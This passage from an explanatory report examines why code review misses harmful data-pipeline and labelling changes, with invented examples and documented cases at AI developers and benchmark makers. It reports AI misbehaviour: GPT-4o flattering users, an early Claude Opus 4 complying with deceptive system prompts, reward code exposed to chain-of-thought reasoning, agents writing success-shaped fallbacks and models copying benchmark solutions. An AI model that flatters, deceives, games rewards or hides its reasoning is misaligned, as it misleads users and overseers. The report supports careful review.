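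Reviewers also often lack a written statement of what the output should be. In the experiment with the discount rule, reviewers could find the bug because the documentation stated that level 2 customers get 10% off. Without that sentence, a rule that starts at level 3 would have looked just as sensible. The description "Skip messages when language detection fails" covers only what the code does. If the pipeline's documentation had also stated that filtering must not noticeably change the mix of languages, the reviewer could have checked the change against that requirement. Some reviewers would still have missed the problem, since only about half the participants in the experiment found the discount bug, even though they had the rule.

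Finally, many reviewers lack knowledge of the subject. The only participant without instructions who found the logged password worked at a bank that sent warning emails about this kind of mistake. For the customer messages, it helps to know that people write to support in very short sentences or mix two languages, and that detectors struggle with both. The staff who answer the messages may know this, but they don't usually review pipeline code.

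Small changes make these gaps harder to notice. In the Chromium OS results, reviewers were more likely to catch a defect in a change that touched fewer directories, which supports keeping changes small. But that benefit applies to faults a reader can find in the code. A small diff in a data change may reassure a reviewer who should be asking how it affects the records.

Configuration changes are an extreme case. Suppose that the language detector in the invented example also reports its confidence, from 0 to 1, and that the pipeline drops any message below a minimum. The engineer could then propose this:

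```
- min_language_confidence: 0.50
+ min_language_confidence: 0.80
```

Both confidence thresholds, 0.50 and 0.80, are plausible, and there is no logic to check. The change could remove a few hundred messages or a hundred thousand, depending on how many have a confidence between the two values. A reviewer who approves the change is in effect trusting the author to have checked that number.

Only 8 of the 187 missed bugs in the Apache projects were configuration bugs, but that doesn't show that reviewers rarely miss badly chosen thresholds. The category mostly covers problems with how the software runs, such as a session time limit that was set wrong. A program with a badly chosen threshold still runs normally, so nobody has a reason to go back to the pull request and complain.

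### More changes than people can read

Participants in both experiments had only one change to review. At work, reviewers always have another one waiting, and AI coding tools have increased the number of changes to review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using AI, and the company reached it about ten months later. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

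| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. If the 89% in the table also held in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

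Despite this, the company's rough measures of quality hardly changed. The merge rate fell only a little, and reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers adjusted for AI users producing more of everything.

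He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. It's much weaker evidence that reviewers missed no more faults than before. A merge rate can stay high because the code is good or because reviewers have stopped objecting. The share of reverts can fall because there are more pull requests of other kinds, and the company may have used AI more for its safer changes. The researchers also warn that these measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

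The measures are almost useless for detecting silent failures, because a developer reverts a change only after somebody notices the damage. The two-line change would count as a success, since it would have merged quickly without a later revert or bug fix.

Reviewers can be careful with AI-written code when they do look at it. At the same company, after the new target, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from all five agents it examined were merged faster on average than those from humans, although four of the agents received more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that a person made with AI closed without explicit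 review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, found that in the median project almost no pull requests were merged without review, whether a human or an agent had written them.

Projects in that last study seem to have used perceived risk to decide which changes could skip review. They merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This is a sensible way to ration attention if people can tell which changes are risky, but it suits data changes poorly, because a new threshold or a rule that skips errors looks like it needs no discussion. Test suites also often serve as automated graders, so a project that merges test changes without review could be changing its labels without review too.

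AI development shows signs of the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had increased while human review comments per line had fallen. The comment rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to say. But the paper also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

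Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of work, such as the integration of a new dataset, and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody could, any release that depended on the work would have to wait. The author of the two-line change could explain every character of it, so an auditor would find the problem only by asking which messages the detector fails on. The author might then realise that nobody had checked.

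## Why do special-case branches that look like safeguards get approved?

Programmers often call a special-case branch a guard when it is meant to protect the rest of the program from bad input. The two lines that skip customer messages are a guard. Guards are good programming practice, so reviewers rarely object to them. In a data pipeline, though, a guard also affects which records a model learns from and how those records are labeled.

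### Five common guards

The customer-support company could add any of the following guards by honest mistake. All five examples are invented.

The simplest guard skips records that fail a condition. Suppose a few customers paste server logs into their messages, which slows the pipeline down, so an engineer drops every message longer than 4,000 characters. Nobody wants server logs in the training set, and the rule removes only 5,000 of 1,000,000 messages. But people with complicated complaints also write long messages. If 20,000 messages carry the label "escalate to a manager" and 2,400 of them are over the limit, the rule removes 0.5% of all messages and 12% of the escalations. A reviewer can find this problem by asking how the records that fail the condition differ from those that pass.

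Another guard assigns a default label when labelling fails:

```
  try:
      label = classify(message.text)
  except Exception:
      label = "not urgent"
```

A branch that labels a message "not urgent" when the classifier fails looks like a safeguard, because a single time-out would otherwise stop the labelling. The default is also a reasonable guess, since 95% of messages aren't urgent. But the failures may happen mostly during outages, when the classifier is overloaded and customers have urgent problems. If it fails on 20,000 messages and 4,000 of them are urgent, 8% of the company's 50,000 urgent messages enter the training set labelled "not urgent". This is probably worse than losing them, because it trains the model to treat such messages as not urgent.

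`except Exception` catches nearly every kind of error, including programming mistakes. If a colleague later renames the field `text`, every call fails, the error handler labels every message "not urgent", and the run finishes normally. The reviewer should ask whether anyone will be able to tell the classifier's labels from the error handler's.

Some guards exempt a named source, customer or file format from a rule. One large customer, Northgate, uses a form that puts the same long header on every message, so the step that removes near-duplicates deletes most of them. An engineer exempts Northgate, which saves 20,000 genuine messages and affects no other customer. A year later, a fault in Northgate's software starts sending every message three times. The exemption lets the copies through, and Northgate's share of the data rises from 2.0% to 5.8%. Copies of one message may also land in both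 the training set and the test set, which inflates the test score. A reviewer can ask what makes Northgate different and whether the code can check for that instead of the name. Here, the code could strip the header and then remove duplicates for everyone.

Exemptions can have good reasons. An engineer at a large company told Shankar and colleagues about hard-coded rules for critical customers in a system that allocated resources. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the company had to reserve resources for hospitals. But such a reason may stop applying, and a later reader can't tell when from a customer's name in the code.

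Repair steps are harder to question because they don't discard anything. Suppose some dates arrive day first and others month first, and the old code rejected any it could not read as day first. An engineer adds a repair that reads the rejected dates as month first. The new code reads 12/25 correctly, because there is no month 25, and a test with that date passes. But it still reads an American customer's 04/03, which means 3 April, as 4 March.

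The same confusion affects every date whose day is 12 or lower, except those where the day and month match, such as 1/1 and 2/2. That is 132 days of the year, so if messages arrive evenly, the code misreads 36% of American dates. When the company uses these dates to label messages "answered late", a reply sent on 4 April to the message of 3 April appears to have taken 31 days. A reviewer should ask which inputs the repair gets wrong, and whether the pipeline keeps the original values so that somebody can undo the repair.

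A pipeline may also fall back on older labels, or on another model, when its usual labeller is unavailable. For example, the company splits its "billing" category into "billing" and "refund" and starts relabelling all its messages. The labelling model becomes unavailable partway through, so the pipeline keeps the old labels for the remaining 300,000 messages. No message is missing and every label is a valid category. But if 30,000 messages are about refunds, spread evenly through the data, 9,000 of them are still labelled "billing". To find these errors, a reviewer could ask whether the pipeline records which model assigned each label, and how often the old and new labels disagree on the same messages.

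Engineers are used to seeing fallbacks in live services. Five of the 18 engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept an older or simpler model to revert to. In a live service, a slightly worse answer is usually better than none, and the worse answers stop when the better model is restored. But a fallback label in a training set stays there until somebody replaces it.

### Why reviewers let them through

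A developer who adds a safeguard can usually point to a run that crashed, while a reviewer who objects has only a suspicion. Asking for error handling to be removed also sounds careless. Most reviewers would need a specific concern before objecting, and the diff doesn't give them one.

Tests don't help much, because a guard rarely runs in them. If one record in 1,000 triggers it, a test sample of 100 records has a 90% chance of never triggering it. If the author adds a test that does trigger it, the test will pass, as it would for the two-line change.

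The condition may also correlate with a property that nobody has mentioned. For a guard that skips records, the share of a group among the skipped records is

g × f₁ / f

where g is the group's share of all records, f₁ is the rate at which the group's records meet the condition, and f is the rate for all records. For non-English messages in the two-line change, this gives 0.06 × 0.25 / 0.018, or 83%. A reviewer may have some idea of g but can't read f₁ or f from the code.

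A condition that tests for errors is especially likely to correlate with some property of the input. People build and test a tool on the inputs they know best, so it tends to fail on unfamiliar ones, such as text in a rare language or files in an old format. The team often has the fewest examples of these inputs.

### Evidence from large storage systems

The best evidence on faulty error handling comes from ordinary software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied five widely used distributed systems, which store or process data across many machines. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures from the systems' bug trackers and traced each one through the discussion, logs, code and repair. They called 48 of them catastrophic because all or most users lost data or normal access to the system.

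In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. This happened in 25% of the other failures.

| What was wrong in the catastrophic failures | Share |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| The code shut the system down in response to too broad a class of errors | 8% |
| The error handler contained a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
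| The handling was wrong in a way specific to the system, but any test that ran it would have exposed the fault | 23% |
| The handling had a more complex fault | 34% |
| The error handling was not at fault | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 58%, the share that Yuan and colleagues thought simple tests of the error handling could easily have detected. The developers had checked for the error in all but one case, so they had anticipated that something might go wrong but had put too little thought into what should happen next.

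None of these were machine-learning systems, and the percentages don't carry over to data pipelines. Users also notice a catastrophic failure, whereas most faults in a training set are silent. The five guards above would probably be harder to catch than the faults behind the 58%, because a simple test would run each guard and pass.

The closest match to the two-line change is one of the complex failures. In HDFS, a distributed file system, a machine with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. HDFS acted on the reports without checking the stored copies and marked the blocks as permanently corrupt, so all users lost access to good data. The two-line change has the same flaw because it treats a failure of the language detector as a defect in the message.

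Yuan and colleagues also built a checker called Aspirator, which analyses Java programs without running them. It warns about three patterns:

- an error handler that is empty or only writes to a log
- a handler that catches a broad class of errors and shuts the program down
- a handler with "TODO" or "FIXME" in its comments

The researchers ran Aspirator on nine systems with a total of 36,745 error handlers. They judged 121 of its warnings to be bugs, called 379 bad practices because they couldn't determine the consequences, and found 115 (19%) to be false positives. They reported 171 cases to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. Most of these systems already used other automated bug-finding tools. According to the researchers, using Aspirator and fixing what it found could have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems they had studied.

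This is an impressive result for such simple rules, and a team could apply similar ones to a data pipeline. But they would miss both the two-line change and the default label. The two-line change tests a returned value rather than handling an exception, and the default-label handler isn't empty and doesn't shut anything down.

The developers' comments help explain why bad handlers stay in the code. In HBase, a distributed database, one empty handler contained only the comment "Will never happen". But a number too large for its field could have triggered the error, and the handler could then have lost data. Another developer replied to a bug report, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". The researchers had some sympathy because they had found five empty handlers in Aspirator's own code.

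### How guards accumulate

Guards tend to stay in a pipeline once they are added. The engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues often needed a long time to find the cause of a bad prediction, so they restored performance with rules and filters in the meantime. At the language-technology company, a model kept misidentifying the Egyptian president because his name can be written in many ways. Fixing the model would have meant going through and relabelling the training data, so an engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings. An engineer working on a customer-support chatbot reported having "a lot of filters", including one that blocked replies mentioning a time, because the model might invent opening hours.

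An engineer at a large company said that removing filters was too risky even after the models had improved, because it might cause unforeseen failures elsewhere. Sculley and colleagues' example of the deleted product-number code shows that this fear is reasonable. Most of the filters described in the interviews corrected live predictions rather than training data, but engineers probably hesitate to remove old data filters for the same reason.

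As a result, adding a guard takes one approval, but removing it requires someone to show that nothing depends on it. Staff turnover makes that harder to show. Five interviewees said turnover made automated data checks hard to sustain, because a colleague who inherited the checks and limits would have trouble interpreting them.

Guards can also add up to a loss that no single review would show. Suppose ten guards each skip 1% of all records but 10% of one small slice. If they act independently, about 90% of the data remains (0.99¹⁰), but only about 35% of the slice (0.9¹⁰). The loss is smaller if the guards skip the same records. Reviewers see one guard at a time, and a 1% loss looks minor.

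### Guards written by coding agents

AI coding agents may add guards more readily than people do. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, describes a pattern in which generated code fails quietly. In his example, a function catches the error when saving data fails, logs a warning, and still returns the status "ok". He suggests that training might encourage this, because people who rate generated code penalize a crash more than a wrong or degraded result.

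To measure the pattern, Parris wrote a scanner and ran it on 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 files from people's, matched by programming language and file size.

| | AI-attributed files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings per file, all languages | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| Serious findings per file, Python only | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| Failed checks for suppressed exceptions | 263 | 185 |
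| Failed checks for scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |

The results support the claim about broad exception handlers but not a general claim about fallbacks, which the scanner flagged about equally often in both groups. An earlier comparison of 300 files per group found almost no difference in Python (0.11 serious findings per file against 0.12), the language of most machine-learning code. Parris is also the study's only author and was testing his own tool. The tool assigns severity by rule of thumb, and he notes that some code it flags may be right in context. The comparison also doesn't test his explanation, because it doesn't vary how the models were trained.

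*Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide to one of its coding models, recommends a standing prompt that forbids broad exception handlers, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks". The prompt also forbids returning early on invalid input without logging or notification. The two-line change breaks the spirit of this rule because it skips messages without recording them. The guide doesn't report how often the model added such code without the prompt, or how well the prompt works.

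Instructions may not be enough. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,550 pull requests by agents in 81 open-source projects. Agents changed logging code less often than people did in 58.4% of the projects, although they wrote more of it when they did. Explicit instructions about logging were rare, and agents failed to follow 67% of the requests for constructive changes. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to the logging, usually without mentioning the problem in a review. If a team asks an agent to count skipped records, a reviewer should therefore check that the code does so.

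### When a guard is right

A pipeline with no guards against malformed records would hardly ever finish a large run. If one record in 100,000 is malformed, a run over 1,000,000 records will contain about ten, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000. A team that stopped for each one would have to keep restarting the pipeline, and would probably gain nothing if the bad records really were junk.

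Stopping too readily can also be a serious fault, as it was in 8% of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. In HDFS, the developers wanted a storage machine to shut down if it was running an incompatible version of the software, but their code shut it down on any error during registration. As a result, a glitch in the central server brought down every storage machine in the cluster.

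Cassandra, another of the systems, took a more moderate approach. Most of its components passed errors up to their callers, and code at the top decided what to do. Cassandra had the fewest bugs per error handler of the nine systems that Aspirator checked. It also had the lowest rate of catastrophic failures in the sample of five systems, 2 out of 40. Other differences between the systems might explain these results, but the approach suits a data pipeline well because code that oversees the whole run can count the bad records, whereas a component processing one of them has no information about the rest.

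Aspirator itself has a well-justified exemption. The researchers told it to ignore errors about missing files because they had found that the vast majority didn't indicate a real problem. They then confirmed that neither this setting nor a similar one for errors during shutdown stopped Aspirator from finding the mistakes behind the catastrophic failures.

### What a reviewer can ask for

Before accepting or rejecting a guard, a reviewer can make the five demands below. They help show whether the team understands the guard's effect or has only assumed it is harmless. Nobody seems to have tested the five together, but each addresses a problem from the studies or the interviews.

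- **A stated reason.** "Skip messages when language detection fails" repeats the code. "The detector fails on empty forms, which have no training value" is a claim that someone can check.
- **A test that triggers the guard.** Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the error handler and working back to an input that reaches it. Records that failed in a real run make better test cases than invented ones, because they may surprise the author.
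- **A logged count.** The count should cover the whole run and the slices that matter, using a property that doesn't come from the step that failed.
- **A limit above which the run stops.** The team can then tolerate a few bad records without also tolerating thousands.
- **An owner.** Somebody has to answer when the run stops, and decide later whether the guard is still needed.

Applied to the two-line change, these demands might produce something like this:

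```
  skipped = []
  for message in messages:
      language = detect_language(message.text)
      if language == ERROR:
          # Reason: the detector fails on empty forms.
          # Owner: support-data team.
          skipped.append(message)
          continue
      message.language = language
      output.append(message)

  log_counts(skipped, by="account_language")
  if len(skipped) > 0.005 * len(messages):
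      raise TooManySkipped
```

An author who believed that only empty forms failed would probably consider a limit of 0.5%, or 5,000 messages, generous. The first full run would skip 18,000 messages and stop. With a limit of 2%, the run would finish, but the log would show that 15,000 of the skipped messages came from accounts set to a language other than English.

The log alone might not be enough, because log messages and alerts are much easier to ignore than a run that stops. In Yuan and colleagues' study, developers had ignored some errors that led to catastrophic failures, but their code had logged all but one of them. The typical failure produced 824 log messages even when reproduced at small scale, so an important one was easy to miss. Alerts can have the same problem. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that about 90% of them needed no immediate action.

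Choosing the limit is difficult. An engineer at a large company said that nobody knew how to set the thresholds for data alerts. For a new guard, a sensible start is to run the changed code on existing data and look at the records it affects. If those are the records the author expected, the team can set the limit a little above their count. If the count is far higher than expected, the team should find out why before setting a limit.

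Specific questions may help AI reviewers too, though the evidence is weak. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, an informal test published in a newsletter, five models wrote code prone to ten common production failures and then reviewed it. They caught the critical failure in about 13% of reviews, but reportedly caught it every time when the tester asked what could break in production, for instance if 1,000 clients called the code at once. A comparable question about the two-line change would be what kinds of message make the detector fail.

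These demands work whether the author made a mistake or meant to change the data, because they concern the records. The rule skips 15,000 non-English messages in either case, and reviewers can find them with the same count. Reviewers therefore don't have to judge the author's motives, which they usually can't do from a diff and would find awkward to raise with a colleague. If a team asks for the same five things with every guard, it isn't accusing anyone, and someone who wrote a sound guard can usually answer quickly.

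The count should come from a run on the real data that someone other than the author can repeat. An honest author may have taken the count from an unrepresentative sample, such as last week's English messages, and would have no reason to doubt the result.

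## What happened in documented cases at AI developers and benchmark makers?

Large AI developers have also trusted checks that missed bad changes. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed described such mistakes anonymously, but a few organisations have published accounts that name the model or benchmark.

### A new reward signal in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

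The cause was probably a change in how OpenAI scored answers. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The code behind these signals is labelling code. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

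Two changes can be harmless alone but harmful together, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.80 and a flattering reply 0.50. Two proposed signals each score the candid reply 0.50 and the flattering one 0.90, and each would take a quarter of the total weight.

| Total reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
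| With either new signal | 0.725 | 0.60 |
| With both new signals | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training would still favour the candid reply after either change alone, but it would favour the flattering one after both. A reviewer who saw a test of only one change would have good reason to approve it.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used, so more thumbs up in the test might only mean that training had taught the model to earn them.

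Some expert testers who talked with the model before launch reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later said this was the wrong decision. OpenAI had also expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it made no announcement and said little about the changes in the release notes.

Staff monitored early use and user feedback, and within two days of the full release they saw that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

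OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. These measures should help, but they apply to the finished model. OpenAI's list of improvements does not cover how it reviews a new reward signal or checks a combination of changes before training on it.

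### A dataset left out and a dataset let in

Anthropic found one of its mistakes before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 often followed harmful system prompts, even extreme ones. In one set of tests, the prompts described apps that would deceive their users, such as a medical adviser meant to sell sham products, and early versions complied in almost every case. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version for deception and sabotage and advised against deploying it. Anthropic thought the model's tendency to follow harmful system prompts largely explained Apollo's results.

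While investigating, Anthropic's researchers found that they had accidentally left a dataset out of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. According to the system card, the report published with the model, it was the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts.

According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic said that restoring the dataset had largely solved the problem. But in the system card, Anthropic says it doesn't think the omission was the only cause, and the repair took several changes to fine-tuning. On the deceptive apps, the final model's compliance fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models. Because that model received all the changes, it's unclear from its improvement how much of the problem came from the missing data.

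This case resembles the two-line change on a larger scale, but a missing dataset should be easier to find. A team can check the list of datasets it meant to use against those the training run loaded, without knowing in advance which records matter.

Anthropic had published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which researchers used system prompts to tell a model a fictional story about its own training. The transcripts entered Claude Opus 4's pretraining data (the large body of text used in the first stage of training) without those prompts. An early version of Opus 4 then filled in parts of the missing story. When a tester asked "How are you?" in the transcripts' format, the model listed the interests of Jones Foods, a chicken company from the experiment, among its goals.

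An ordinary filter would have flagged little in these records, because each transcript was readable text. Only someone who knew the experiment would have noticed that the system prompt was missing.

Anthropic noticed the effect while assessing how an early version of Opus 4 behaved. It trained the model to answer prompts from the experiment as an older Claude model would, which removed most of the effect. It also began adding machine-readable markers called canary strings to the transcripts it publishes, so that other pipelines can recognise and exclude them. Anthropic still can't rely on tests based on that experiment for Opus 4 as it did for earlier models.

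### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Developers therefore try to keep it away from the code that calculates rewards, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good might learn to write reassuring text whatever it was doing. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on such text.

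In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. In some episodes, that code included preference models, which score how good a response looks. The error occurred only in tasks that involved using a computer through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

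A reward function that receives too much text still returns a valid reward, so an error like this doesn't necessarily cause a failure. Before training, Anthropic checks its tasks for reward hacks (ways to earn the reward without doing the work) and for prompts that don't match their rewards. Reasoning text in the reward code's input doesn't clearly belong to either category. The checks have caught numerous problems, but Anthropic knows they missed some and hasn't measured how well they work.

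Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed the final model, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason in ways its text doesn't show. The passage disclosing the error describes its extent and possible effects, but not how anyone noticed it.

The sharpest outside criticism is in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, the usual name for the reasoning text). An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process once it noticed that error.

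The criticism seems fair, because this rule is much easier to test than most requirements for training data. A team could put a random word in the reasoning text of a test episode and stop the run if the word appeared in the reward code's input.

### Test suites that reject correct answers

Benchmark makers write labelling code too, because a benchmark's test suite or answer key determines which solutions count as correct. The scores rank models, and OpenAI also uses them in decisions about safety and release.

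SWE-bench, published in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, then writes its own fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the model wasn't given. Some check that the bug is gone and others that the rest of the program still works, and the fix must pass all of them.

OpenAI knew some of these tests were unfair. In 2024 it had software engineers screen 1,699 problems, with three working independently on each, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress.

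For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI selected 138 of the benchmark's problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. OpenAI found that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests, the description or both.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one problem came from a code change that fixed three faults, but the description covered only one.

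The original programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, and they may have been adequate for that. The tests became unfair when the benchmark used them to judge every possible repair. A reviewer who read only the test file might not notice the problem.

The 59.4% figure covers only problems that o3, a strong model, didn't solve consistently. Unfair tests are one reason a model fails, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share across the benchmark would be about 16%. They probably aren't all sound, but OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find their faults. A test that accepts wrong repairs makes a problem look easy, and the audit left out the problems that o3 solved consistently.

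Even 82 flawed problems could explain much of the slow progress. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score of 80.9%.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about it from the project's release notes. OpenAI then tested models from three developers, including its own, and all of them could reproduce details of some original repairs or problem descriptions. An overly strict test therefore favors a model that was trained on the original repair.

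OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also draws on the history of real projects. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 of them broken. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken.

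From these two results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true share could be higher, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter didn't get the deeper review. The engineers also found more tests than the agents did that check too little and let an incomplete repair pass. They named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

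The best score on these tasks had reached 80.3%, which means the top model failed 144 of them. It must therefore have received credit for at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents' review found broken. Some of those tasks probably had tests that were too lenient, while in others the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or had access to the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

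Benchmarks that experts write from scratch can have the same problem. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI runs with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of these and removed 12.

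Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. Secrecy helps keep the answers out of training data, but it also means few outsiders can find mistakes.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public tasks) | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 | 350 |
| Selected for close review | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that a filter flagged | None singled out; the AI-assisted review covered the benchmark |
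| Found faulty | 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | 147 |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | At least 27% or 34% | 42% |

OpenAI's engineers counted only the flaws in SWE-bench Verified that made a problem extremely difficult or impossible, whereas Epoch's 42% includes every problem Epoch corrected or removed. These shares therefore can't be used to rank the three benchmarks by quality.

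A published score can also mislead when the grader works properly. Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark. The runs behind the published scores did not yet include that change, so anyone who tried to reproduce the scores from the description would have used the wrong grader.

### Which mistakes become public

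None of these organisations reports that a program crashed or that a code reviewer caught the mistake. Those that explain how they noticed it were looking at results, such as users' reactions, a model's strange behaviour or a benchmark score that had almost stopped rising. None of the organisations shows the code that changed, so an outsider can't tell whether a reviewer could have noticed that Claude Opus 4's training lacked a dataset, or whether anyone reviewed that part of the setup.

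The documented cases don't prove that code review is ineffective for such changes, because if a reviewer catches a missing dataset, the author puts it back and the company has nothing to announce.

Companies also have more reason to look for some faults than others. A developer benefits from exposing tests that reject correct answers, because its own models then look better. It has less to gain from finding tests that accept wrong answers. The way OpenAI selected problems from SWE-bench Verified suited the search for tests that reject correct answers. However, OpenAI also reported tests in SWE-Bench Pro that accept wrong answers, and it published evidence that its own model had seen benchmark solutions.

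Most of the training mistakes described here are Anthropic's, but that may only mean that Anthropic discloses more of them. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the omitted dataset or the exposed reasoning if Anthropic had left them out of its reports. OpenAI, by contrast, could hardly have kept quiet about GPT-4o's flattery, since millions of people could see it. Even Anthropic withheld parts of its risk report to protect intellectual property. None of these accounts gives the number of data changes a company makes, so readers can't work out from them how often such changes go wrong.

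## What does comparing the data before and after a change reveal?

Before anyone approves a change, its author can run the old and new code on the same input and examine the records that come out differently, without waiting for a finished model. This practice, called output comparison, shows the reviewer how the change affects the records, which the diff leaves out.

### The procedure

The author first freezes the input by saving a copy that nobody changes afterwards. Otherwise the old output might come from last week's messages and the new output from this week's, and nobody could tell whether a difference came from the code or the messages. *Automated data validation* (2019), an industrial report on checking new versions of a dataset, covers the reverse situation, in which the code stays the same and the data change, so differences between versions are expected. With a frozen input, differences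 have to come from the code or from any randomness in the pipeline.

The author then runs both versions and matches each record in the old output with the same record in the new one. For this to work, each record needs an identifier that is assigned before any step can drop the record and that later steps don't change. DataTrove, Hugging Face's pipeline library, gives every document a unique id, according to its documentation on PyPI, a public archive of Python software. If the customer-support pipeline numbered messages by their position in the output, the first skipped message would lower the number of every later message by one, and the comparison would report almost every message as altered.

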